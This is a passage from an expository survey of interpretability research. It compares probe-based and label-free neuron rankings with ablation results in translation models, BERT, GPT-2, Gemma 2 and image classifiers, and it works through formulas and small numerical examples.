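Some of the damage may come from neurons that rank high in both the cross-model and probe rankings. Among the top cross-model neurons, Dalvi and colleagues found several that track a word's position in the sentence and others that respond to relations, conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. Conjunctions, determiners and punctuation have their own part-of-speech tags, and the probe's ranking algorithm selects neurons for every tag. Removing neurons in part-of-speech order would then remove some that translation depends on, interspersed with the several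 dozen that the probe uses for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dalvi and colleagues don't report the size of the overlap for part of speech, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the experiment, that position and closed-class categories (small, fixed sets of words such as conjunctions) are more critical to translation than "linguistic concepts". But a conjunction is surely a linguistic concept, and it is one of the labels the part-of-speech probe learned. A more careful reading is that a ranking for a whole set of labels includes many neurons that translation doesn't need. The survey calls the importance of linguistic concepts for a model's performance a "less explored area" and cites only this comparison on the question.

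### Four rankings and their cost in BLEU

Bau and colleagues studied the label-free approach in more detail. They trained 18 models, each on 500,000 sentences of United Nations text. Fifteen translated from English, three each into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and the other three reproduced the English sentence. The researchers ranked the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer, and they also tested their rankings by ablating neurons in the model.

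They compared four rankings. MaxCorr is cross-model correlation with the absolute value. MinCorr finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and uses the worst of these matches as its score:

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_j^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\ \max_{j'}\ \big|\rho(x_j^m,\, x_{j'}^{m'})\big|$$

A neuron with a close match in only one other model ranks high on MaxCorr and low on MinCorr. LinReg uses linear regression to predict a neuron's activation from all the neurons of another model, and ranks the neuron by the prediction error. It can find information that is in one neuron in this model but spread over many in another. SVCCA ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, by how well they match directions in another model.

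The table gives the losses for an English-Spanish model. Its last column describes the ten neurons or directions at the top of each ranking.

| Ranking | BLEU lost, top removed | BLEU lost, bottom removed | What the top ten track |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 15–20 (50 neurons) | 2–3 (50 neurons) | Three mainly position, three mainly the word itself, four neither |
| MinCorr | 15–20 (50 neurons) | 2–3 (50 neurons) | Eight mainly position |
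| LinReg | 15–20 (50 neurons) | 2–3 (50 neurons) | Seven mainly the word itself |
| SVCCA | 15 (5 directions) | Much less than from the top | One mainly position, nine mainly the word itself |

The 50 neurons removed here are a tenth of the layer, whereas Dalvi and colleagues removed a fortieth of a larger set, so the losses aren't directly comparable. Sajjad and colleagues state in their survey that this experiment compared the top neurons with random ones. But Bau and colleagues, who ran it, describe removing neurons from the top and bottom of each ranking, so it lacks a comparison with random neurons, as does the comparison with part of speech.

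The last column suggests that even a main-task ranking shouldn't be read as the definitive list of important neurons. MinCorr and LinReg share only five of their top ten neurons, and their top neurons tend to carry different kinds of information, yet removing the top 50 from either ranking lowers BLEU by about the same amount. A model can apparently lose quality in several ways.

### Position, parentheses and noun phrases

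To find out what a neuron tracks, Bau and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in its activation disappears once the word's position in the sentence is known:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(x \mid \text{position})\big]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

A word's position in the sentence explains 92% and 88% of the variance in the activations of the two neurons ranked highest by MaxCorr. It would explain 100% if a neuron always had the same activation at a given position. The identity of the word explains only 10% and 8%, so these neurons work much like counters.

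A part-of-speech probe is unlikely to rank such a neuron highly, because a word's position is little help in predicting whether it is a noun or a verb, while its identity is nearly enough. Another probe showed that this limitation comes from the label. Dalvi and colleagues trained it to predict whether a word was at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. Its top neuron had a strongly negative activation at the start of a sentence, close to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. They report that this probe's top neurons are the same ones that cross-model correlation finds. A probe can therefore lead to neurons that matter for translation if the researcher happens to choose a label that translation relies on. Position was a promising choice because earlier work had already found it to be important in translation models.

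Bau and colleagues also made the comparison in the other direction, starting from a label. They used the F1 score to measure how well each neuron, on its own, could tell whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They then looked up the MaxCorr rank of the best neuron in each of the 15 translation models.

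The neuron that best detected parentheses was about 5th out of 500 in the main-task ranking in all three English-Chinese models, but about 119th in one English-Arabic model and about 140th in one English-French model. So the best neuron for a label can rank near the top in one model and far down in another. However, the two low-ranked neurons were poor detectors, with F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.37, and the second-best neurons in those models did almost as well. Those two models probably had no neuron devoted to parentheses. In the other 13 models, the best neuron scored between 0.54 and 0.76 and ranked between about 4th and 37th.

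Bau and colleagues looked for the neuron that best predicted whether a word begins, continues or lies outside a noun phrase. In one English-Chinese model, the best neuron was right 64% of the time and ranked about 22nd by MaxCorr. In another, it was right 65% of the time and ranked about 187th. Neurons that predict the label about equally well, in models trained for the same task, can therefore be far apart in a ranking meant to reflect their importance to that task.

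Neither example measures the loss from removing the individual neuron. The ranks come from correlations between models, and the ablation results support them only for groups of neurons. The ranks also depend heavily on the method. In one English-Arabic model, a parentheses neuron ranks about 4th by MaxCorr, 67th by LinReg and 117th by MinCorr. Removing the top 50 neurons would therefore remove this one under MaxCorr but not under LinReg or MinCorr.

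### Important neurons that no label finds

A probe ranking can include neurons that are unnecessary for translation and omit necessary ones. The omissions are harder to notice because a researcher who sees only the ranking has no reason to look for neurons outside it.

Bau and colleagues found that one of the neurons MaxCorr ranked highly responds strongly to numbers at the beginning of a sentence, but not to numbers elsewhere or to other opening words. Many sentences in United Nations documents begin with a paragraph number such as "31.", and the neuron seems to detect the start of a list item. Bau and colleagues remark that it would be difficult to think of a prediction task for this behavior in advance.

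Part-of-speech and position probes would probably both give only modest weight to this neuron, which activates for numbers at the start of a sentence. A part-of-speech probe learns one label for all numbers, including those in the middle of a sentence, where the neuron doesn't activate. The neuron also doesn't activate for most first words, so it is a poor match for a position probe's "beginning of sentence" label. Other neurons would predict either label better. A probe trained on the label "number at the start of a sentence" would identify the neuron immediately, but anyone who hadn't already seen the neuron would be unlikely to annotate that.

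Simple labels also fail to describe four of the top ten neurons in the MaxCorr ranking. Position explains at most 11% of the variance in each, and word identity at most 30%. One of the four, neuron 221, appears to be the one that detects the beginnings of noun phrases with 79% accuracy. Neither measure accounts for the role of the other three.

With more labels, researchers would miss fewer neurons, but they could not know when they had found them all. Label-free rankings don't have this problem, but they don't show what a neuron does, so someone still has to look at its activations or test it against labels afterwards, as Bau and colleagues did.

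### Later tests on transformers

Researchers have since repeated parts of this work on transformers. Antverg and Belinkov tested probe rankings by ablation in multilingual BERT. Their results were less orderly than those from the LSTM translators. In most configurations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's error rate. In some configurations, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better than removing the highest-ranked first.

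Cross-model correlation has fared better. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied it to five versions of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Their neurons are units inside the feed-forward layers. They also added a baseline that the translation studies lacked. With tens of thousands of candidates, some pair of neurons will correlate by chance or because both respond to common words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mixed the neurons of each layer in the other model at random, found the best match among the mixtures, and subtracted it:

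$$\text{excess}_j = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m' \in M} \Big( \max_{j'} \rho_{j,j'} - \max_{j'} \bar{\rho}_{j,j'} \Big)$$

The bar marks correlations with the mixtures, and $M$ is the set of other models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 exceeded 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron "universal", compared with 4.16% in the small version. Many universal neurons respond to one word or part of a word, and others track position, plurals, negation or verb forms. Bau and colleagues had found the same types in translation models, which have a different architecture and a different main task.

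Gurnee and colleagues also describe a neuron that word labels would be unlikely to reveal, which they found by looking for large weights rather than by correlation. It sits in the last layer of the medium-sized model and has large output weights, yet it hardly favours any next word over another. Before the model calculates probabilities, it divides the final vector by a measure of its spread. A large contribution from this neuron increases the spread, which shrinks the differences between the scores of all candidate words. If the gap between two words' scores shrinks from 2 to 1, for example, the odds between them fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1. When the researchers fixed the neuron at high values, the model's predictions became less certain, but its ranking of the correct next word hardly changed. They caution that the model may not use the neuron as a general control of uncertainty.

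*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) added the ablation, using five small GPT-2 models at three points in training, when between 4.7% and 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons were universal. Zeroing these neurons increased the models' prediction error and shifted their next-word probabilities substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Zeroing the non-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this means that the models could lose about 95% of their feed-forward neurons with almost no effect, which would be very surprising. The paper calls the non-universal neurons a control group but doesn't give the group's size, so the contrast is hard to assess. It also doesn't compare the results with a probe ranking.

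*Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) divides the neurons of a multilingual translator into general ones and ones specific to a language pair, by their importance for translation. Zeroing a random 20% of the general neurons lowered BLEU by about 15 to 20 points for every language pair. Zeroing half of the neurons specific to one pair made translation much worse for that pair but only slightly worse for the others.

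The English-French experiment didn't include a comparison with random neurons, but *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) does. It removes units identified as syntactic and, separately, random units drawn with five different seeds. When the units were dimensions of the hidden state, which Dalvi and colleagues call neurons, removing the syntactic ones reduced accuracy by almost exactly as much as removing random ones. When they were units inside the attention and feed-forward components, removing the syntactic ones reduced accuracy by about 3%, against less than 1% for random ones. Because the study tests language models and measures accuracy rather than BLEU, it can't establish how removing random neurons would have affected the 2018 translation models. But it weakens the assumption that removing the part-of-speech neurons would have done more damage than removing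 random ones.

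## Why a neuron can predict a label that the model does not use

A probe's weight on a neuron and the neuron's effect on the main task come from separate calculations, and only the second involves the rest of the network. The difference is easiest to see with a probe that predicts a numerical label $y$ by least squares. If the activations $h$ and the label all average zero, the weights with the smallest squared error are

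$$w = \Sigma_{hh}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{hy}$$

where $\Sigma_{hh}$ holds the covariances of the activations with each other and $\Sigma_{hy}$ their covariances with the label. The main task has a loss $L$, the error that training reduces. If the activations change by small amounts $\Delta h_j$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\,\Delta h_j$$

The derivative $\partial L / \partial h_j$ measures how fast the loss changes with neuron $j$'s activation. It depends on all the later weights through which the neuron affects the output, and none of those weights appears in the formula for the probe. The penalised logistic probes of Linguistic Correlation Analysis have no such simple formula, but they are also trained only on activations and labels.

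### A network with two neurons

Take a label $y$ and a main-task variable $m$ that are each +1 or −1 equally often and have nothing to do with each other. The network has two neurons, $h_1 = y$ and $h_2 = m$, and its output is

$$o = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2$$

The model predicts $m = +1$ when $o$ is positive and $m = -1$ when $o$ is negative, and its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m o})$. The two activations are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the probe's weight on each activation is that activation's covariance with the label.

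| Neuron | Probe weight for $y$ | Output weight | Loss with the neuron intact | Loss with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The probe ranks $h_1$ first and $h_2$ last, but removing $h_1$ has no effect on the network, while removing $h_2$ reduces its accuracy to chance. Improving the probe would not correct this ranking, because its weights are already exactly right for predicting $y$.

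The approximation for $\Delta L$ is correct for $h_1$, because the derivative is zero whatever the neuron's activation. For $h_2$, it predicts a rise of 0.24, but the true rise is 0.57. The formula is reliable only for small changes, and setting a neuron to zero is often a large one.

The zero derivative also explains how a neuron like $h_1$ can remain after training. Training adjusts the weights that feed $h_1$ in proportion to $\partial L / \partial h_1$, so it leaves them unchanged. Unless some penalty shrinks unused weights, $h_1$ continues to track whatever it tracked at the start of training.

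### Where unused labels come from

A neuron can respond to a label as sharply as any other in its layer and still hardly affect the output. In real networks, this happens more often because later layers give the neuron little weight, or because its effects along several paths roughly cancel, than because its output weight is exactly zero, which is rare.

A label the network does not use can also correlate with something it does use. Remove $h_1$ from the example and let $y$ agree with $m$ in 90% of cases. The probe now gives $h_2$ a weight of 0.8 and predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Removing $h_2$ ruins the main task, so a researcher who ablates it might conclude that the network uses $y$, although it uses only $m$. Part of speech is especially prone to this problem because it correlates with the word's identity, which a translator needs. Word position may have the same problem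 because it correlates with a word's syntactic role.

Finally, information about the label may already be in the input. Many networks begin with word embeddings, vectors that an earlier training run produced for a different purpose. If those vectors already distinguish past from present tense, the next layers may pass the distinction along even if the main task does not require it.

### Training data that make tense useless

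In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties they don't need by building training sets in which a property could not help with the main task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs of a standard dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense is then the same in every example, so it cannot help tell the three answers apart. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

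For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. One network adds up the embeddings of a sentence's words. The other three are bidirectional LSTMs that summarise the sentence by the average, the maximum or the last of their states. A probe with one hidden layer then predicted the tense of the main verb from the sentence vector. Half the test sentences were in each tense, and none of the words that carried the tense appeared in both the probe's training and test data, which limits memorisation. The table gives the probe's accuracy, first for networks that started from pretrained embeddings and then for those that started from random ones.

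| Network | Pretrained, ordinary pairs | Pretrained, past tense only | Random, ordinary pairs | Random, past tense only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of embeddings | 82.4% | 82.2% | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| LSTM, average | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% | 63.9% | 62.9% |

Making tense useless for the main task had almost no effect on the probe's accuracy in predicting it. The same was true of subject and object number, where the largest drop was 2.6 points. Starting from random embeddings instead of pretrained ones reduced accuracy on tense by 16 to 21 points, though it stayed more than ten points above chance. Most of the tense information in these sentence vectors therefore came from the embeddings' earlier training rather than from learning the main task.

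Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser and simple rules, which agreed with the probing benchmark's tense labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences must have ended up in the control sets. They therefore also ran a version with synthetic data that they fully controlled. The sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and a hypothesis followed from its premise if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter of some strings, and the auxiliary task was to tell whether a string contained a c.

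| Condition | Strings that received a c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises beginning with a | 93.6% |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses beginning with a | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings whenever the hypothesis follows | 100% |

The networks solved the main task perfectly in every condition, and a probe that always guessed the more common answer would have been right 50.2% of the time. The noise condition is the most informative because the letter c had no connection with the answer or with any other feature of the strings. In the other three conditions, the network could have used the letter as a clue to something relevant. Ravichander and colleagues also found that smaller networks, with as few as 10 units, did the main task equally well but encoded less about the letter c. Spare capacity therefore seems to encourage this incidental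 encoding.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property that its task does not require, but they do not show whether the network's output depends on that property anyway. If every training sentence is in the past tense, a weight that reads a tense neuron just adds a constant to the output, and little in training pushes that weight to zero. The network's answer might then change when the input is a present-tense sentence. Researchers can find out only by altering the tense information and observing the output.

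### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for six properties in BERT. They erased a property from the last layer's vectors, ran BERT's word-prediction layer on the altered vectors, and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

Their tool, iterative nullspace projection, starts from a linear probe. If the probe reads a property along the direction $w$, scaled to length 1, the method subtracts the part of each vector that lies in that direction:

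$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $w \cdot h$ is 2, so $h'$ is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's score for the new vector is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Every other altered vector also scores 0, so this probe can no longer tell the labels apart. A new probe might still succeed along another direction, so the method trains one on the altered vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. With several labels, each round removes one direction per label. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels and needed 22 rounds, which removed 264 directions.

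Removing that many directions from a vector of 768 numbers could lower accuracy regardless of what information they held. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if removing it lowered accuracy more. As a second control, they added the correct labels as extra input to BERT's prediction layer and retrained that layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label information is enough to explain the drop.

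The table shows results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT normally gets about 94% of these predictions right. The fine-grained tags distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | With the labels given back |
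|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of encoded information that went unused. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared to 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Part of speech seems to matter a good deal more. This difference can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy, since it scored higher on phrase boundaries than on dependency labels.

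Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, which must mean 0.085, because the measure cannot exceed 1. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so this test could easily have missed a moderate one. They also removed from 22 to 738 directions, depending on the property, and they warn against comparing properties with each other for that reason. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence than the correlation.

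Even that result applies only to the end of the network. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered its accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing them from the middle layers lowered it further. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and leave them in the vectors afterwards, where a probe can still find them. Removing information from a layer therefore tests only whether later layers use it.

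Removing part-of-speech information also reduced accuracy much more for some tags than for others. In the hidden-word setting, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". This fits the suspicion from the translation experiments that the main task depends on only some of the tags.

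The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, with accuracy 6 to 13 points below normal. BERT's later layers had evidently rebuilt the information from what remained. A small drop in performance after removal from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

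### When the removal damages something else

A large loss can also mislead. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may put weight on main-task features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples.

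Four points $(c, m)$ show how this happens, where $c$ is a feature that carries the label and $m$ is a feature that carries the main task. The points (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the label +1, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) have the label −1. A probe that uses only $c$ is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that uses $c + m$ is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, so training favors it. Its margin is larger because $m$ has the same sign as the label on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two points that are hardest to separate by $c$ alone.

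Nullspace projection then removes the direction of $c + m$, which replaces $m$ with $(m - c)/2$. At (1, 1) this is zero. A main-task classifier that used only the sign of $m$ was right on all four points before the projection, but now has to guess on two. In amnesic probing, this drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier used the label, although it never did. The classifier's input now depends on $c$, so the projection has introduced the dependence it was supposed to remove.

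Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted property had only one value, so using it could not help, and then ran the projection. In a synthetic task, accuracy on the main task always fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster the more closely the two labels agreed. In natural language inference, with negation words as the property, accuracy fell to chance whenever the labels were correlated at all. In two tasks on tweets, with the author's gender and race as the properties, it ended below 60%. Removing random directions is a poor check for this failure, because they will seldom overlap with the main task's features as much as a probe's directions do.

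Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties and compared nullspace projection with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average of all other words. LEACE also removes one direction per label, and is proven to remove all linear information about the label. The figures below are BERT's accuracies at predicting words that the input leaves unmasked, where its accuracy before any removal is 94.1%.

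| Property removed | Nullspace projection | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% |

In this rerun, removing random directions did more damage than nullspace projection for two of the three properties, so the method failed its control. For fine part of speech, it removed 765 directions instead of the original 585, and the contrast that Elazar and colleagues had found (12.3% against 56.5%) disappeared. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to random factors, such as the probes' starting weights, that affect how many rounds the method needs. They report a single run of each experiment but say that other runs gave similar results.

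The other two methods support a more modest version of the original finding. BERT does use part of speech and dependency labels to predict words, but removing fine part of speech lowers its accuracy by 23 to 29 points, not the 82 first reported. Removing equally few random directions barely lowers accuracy, and restoring the labels raised it to about 97% for all three properties. This revision comes from the same line of research, since Ravfogel, who helped develop nullspace projection and amnesic probing, also co-wrote LEACE. *Amnesic Probing* had already noted that the approach does not depend on one removal method.

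The reply only partly answers the objection from Kumar and colleagues. In the four-point example, the average of $m$ is zero for both labels, so mean projection removes $c$ and leaves $m$ unchanged. But if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were three times as common as the other two points, the averages for the two labels would be (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and removing the difference between them would also alter $m$. When a label is correlated with something the model uses, a linear method can't remove all trace of the label without also altering what the model uses.

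### Directions and features in recent models

Probes can find information in recent models that the models apparently do not need. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slow and one fast, before it answers. Linear probes on the slow state predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row with 88.3% accuracy, and whether a path through a maze was valid with 95.7%. Removing a probe's direction while the network ran had little effect on its solutions, and no more than removing a random direction. The network does need the slow state as a whole, because setting all of it to zero at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points.

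This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model does not use the information. Each intervention removed only one direction from a state of 512 numbers, whereas BERT needed dozens or hundreds removed before probes failed, and the network may hold other copies of the information elsewhere. The maze results show more clearly that similar probe accuracy does not imply similar effects on the output. Probes could predict path validity almost as well from the fast state (92.1%) as from the slow one. But swapping in the fast state from another maze, at any step from the fourth on, destroyed 43% to 56% of the valid paths, while swapping the slow state did almost nothing until the last step.

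Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two quantities from the start of this section in a much larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They gave it factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction $w$ along which true and false statements differ. They divided the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, here 16,384. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and, for each input, an activation $f_i$. They ranked the features in two ways:

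$$\text{probe score}_i = \lvert w \cdot d_i \rvert, \qquad \text{model score}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\lvert \frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i} \right\rvert\,\right]$$

where $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Of the 100 features with the highest probe scores, 12 were also among the 100 with the highest model scores. Chance would give 0.6, so the rankings are related, but the probe score misses most of the features to which the output is sensitive.

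They then removed sets of 16 features from the running model and measured how often its answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the probe score and the activations | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe scores | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model scores | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

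The features with the highest probe scores moved the probe's reading three times as far as those high on both rankings, but changed half as many answers. They still changed several times as many answers as random features did. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so that direction also matters to the model. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the problem is ranking features only by their alignment with the probe. Removing a feature that aligns with the probe changes little if the feature is rarely active. The set chosen partly by activation did best, even though its selection used only the probe's output, not the model's answers.

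The formula for $\Delta L$ explains why both simple rankings did poorly. The effect of removing a feature depends on its activation, which sets the size of the change, multiplied by the derivative. The probe score includes neither, and the model score includes only the derivative. These results come from one model, one layer and one task. The contrast was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the rest. In that test, 12.2% of answers changed for features high on both rankings, compared with 8.5% for features high only on the probe's.

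The main analysis excluded a second probe, a logistic regression, because its top features depended on the penalty. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty setting tested, but the top 30 features under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the top 30 under no penalty. The choice of penalty poses the same problem for Linguistic Correlation Analysis.

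### From directions to single neurons

The BERT and puzzle experiments concern directions, and the Gemma experiment concerns learned features. A neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The argument from the two formulas therefore applies to neurons unchanged, as does the point that a large weight on a rarely active neuron means little. The percentages don't apply to neurons, because removing a direction usually changes many neurons slightly, while removing a neuron deletes everything it carries, including information unrelated to the label.

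Removing a property from a whole representation tells us more about single neurons when it does no damage than when it does. Removing linear information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not make its word predictions worse. So if the neurons that rank highest for phrase boundaries in that layer matter for word prediction, that information isn't the reason, at least when the word is visible in the input. Removing part of speech did make the predictions worse, but this doesn't show which neurons were responsible. Elazar and colleagues studied whole representations partly because there are far too many possible sets of neurons to test.

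## Damage to the whole task versus damage to one property

Whether a neuron looks important after ablation depends on which predictions the researcher counts. Suppose that 2% of the words in a text depend on a grammatical property, and that removing neuron A cuts a language model's accuracy on those words from 90% to 50% without affecting any others. In a test of 10,000 words, 200 depend on the property and the model gets 80 more of them wrong, so its overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points. If removing neuron B lowers accuracy by one point on every kind of word, it reduces overall accuracy more than removing A does, even though removing A reduces accuracy on the words that depend on the property by forty times as much.

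In general, if a share $p$ of the words depends on the property,

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{property}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the accuracy lost on that group of words. The total alone doesn't reveal the two parts. A loss of 0.8 points could come from 40 points on 2% of the words or from 0.8 points on all of them.

How much a rare property affects perplexity depends on how badly the model fails on it. If the probability of the correct word falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on 2% of the words, a perplexity of 20 rises to about 20.2. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.0001 on the same words, perplexity rises to about 24. Accuracy may not change at all in the first case, since a word at 0.5 is usually still the model's first choice. BLEU also scores a whole test set at once, so the losses in the translation experiments don't show which kinds of words were translated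 worse.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about this choice of score since 2018. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of picture matter more to a network than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

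where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class with the highest average, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. (This is unrelated to probe selectivity.)

Morcos and colleagues used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The last two are convolutional, and in them a "unit" is a feature map, the grid of activations that one learned filter produces as it scans the picture. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

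A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would do. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

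Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation between selectivity and ablation damage for each layer separately. Most of the negative relationship came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Depth therefore doesn't explain the negative figure, even though later layers have more selective units and ablation does less damage there. The results were similar when they used mutual information, which also captures small amounts of information about many classes. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

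This is discouraging for anyone who ranks neurons by a label. The labels in these experiments belong to the main task, since they are the answers the network has to give. Part of speech is one step further from what a translator or a language model has to produce.

### The damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an older convolutional design, which they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

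The two results are consistent. The test set has 200 pictures of each scene, so each class contributes 1/365 of the total. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower overall accuracy by 23/365 and 15/365 of a point, or about 0.1 points together, which is half of the overall loss.

Many other units behave like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

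With 365 classes, the largest drop may be large by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random and removed one rotated direction at a time. The largest class drop was usually smaller than when they removed a unit, which suggests that the units do specialise.

Selectivity was a better guide to this kind of damage. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the worst-hit class, but the less it tended to hurt overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Selectivity is still far from reliable for predicting which class will suffer most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to make this prediction from a unit's selectivity for every class. In networks the classifier had not seen, it was right for 38% of units, which is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random.

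They also removed units in groups, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. Performance on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random groups made a negligible difference. A few units therefore carry much of what the network needs for a class. But the researchers chose these units by the damage their removal caused, so the result isn't evidence for ranking units by selectivity.

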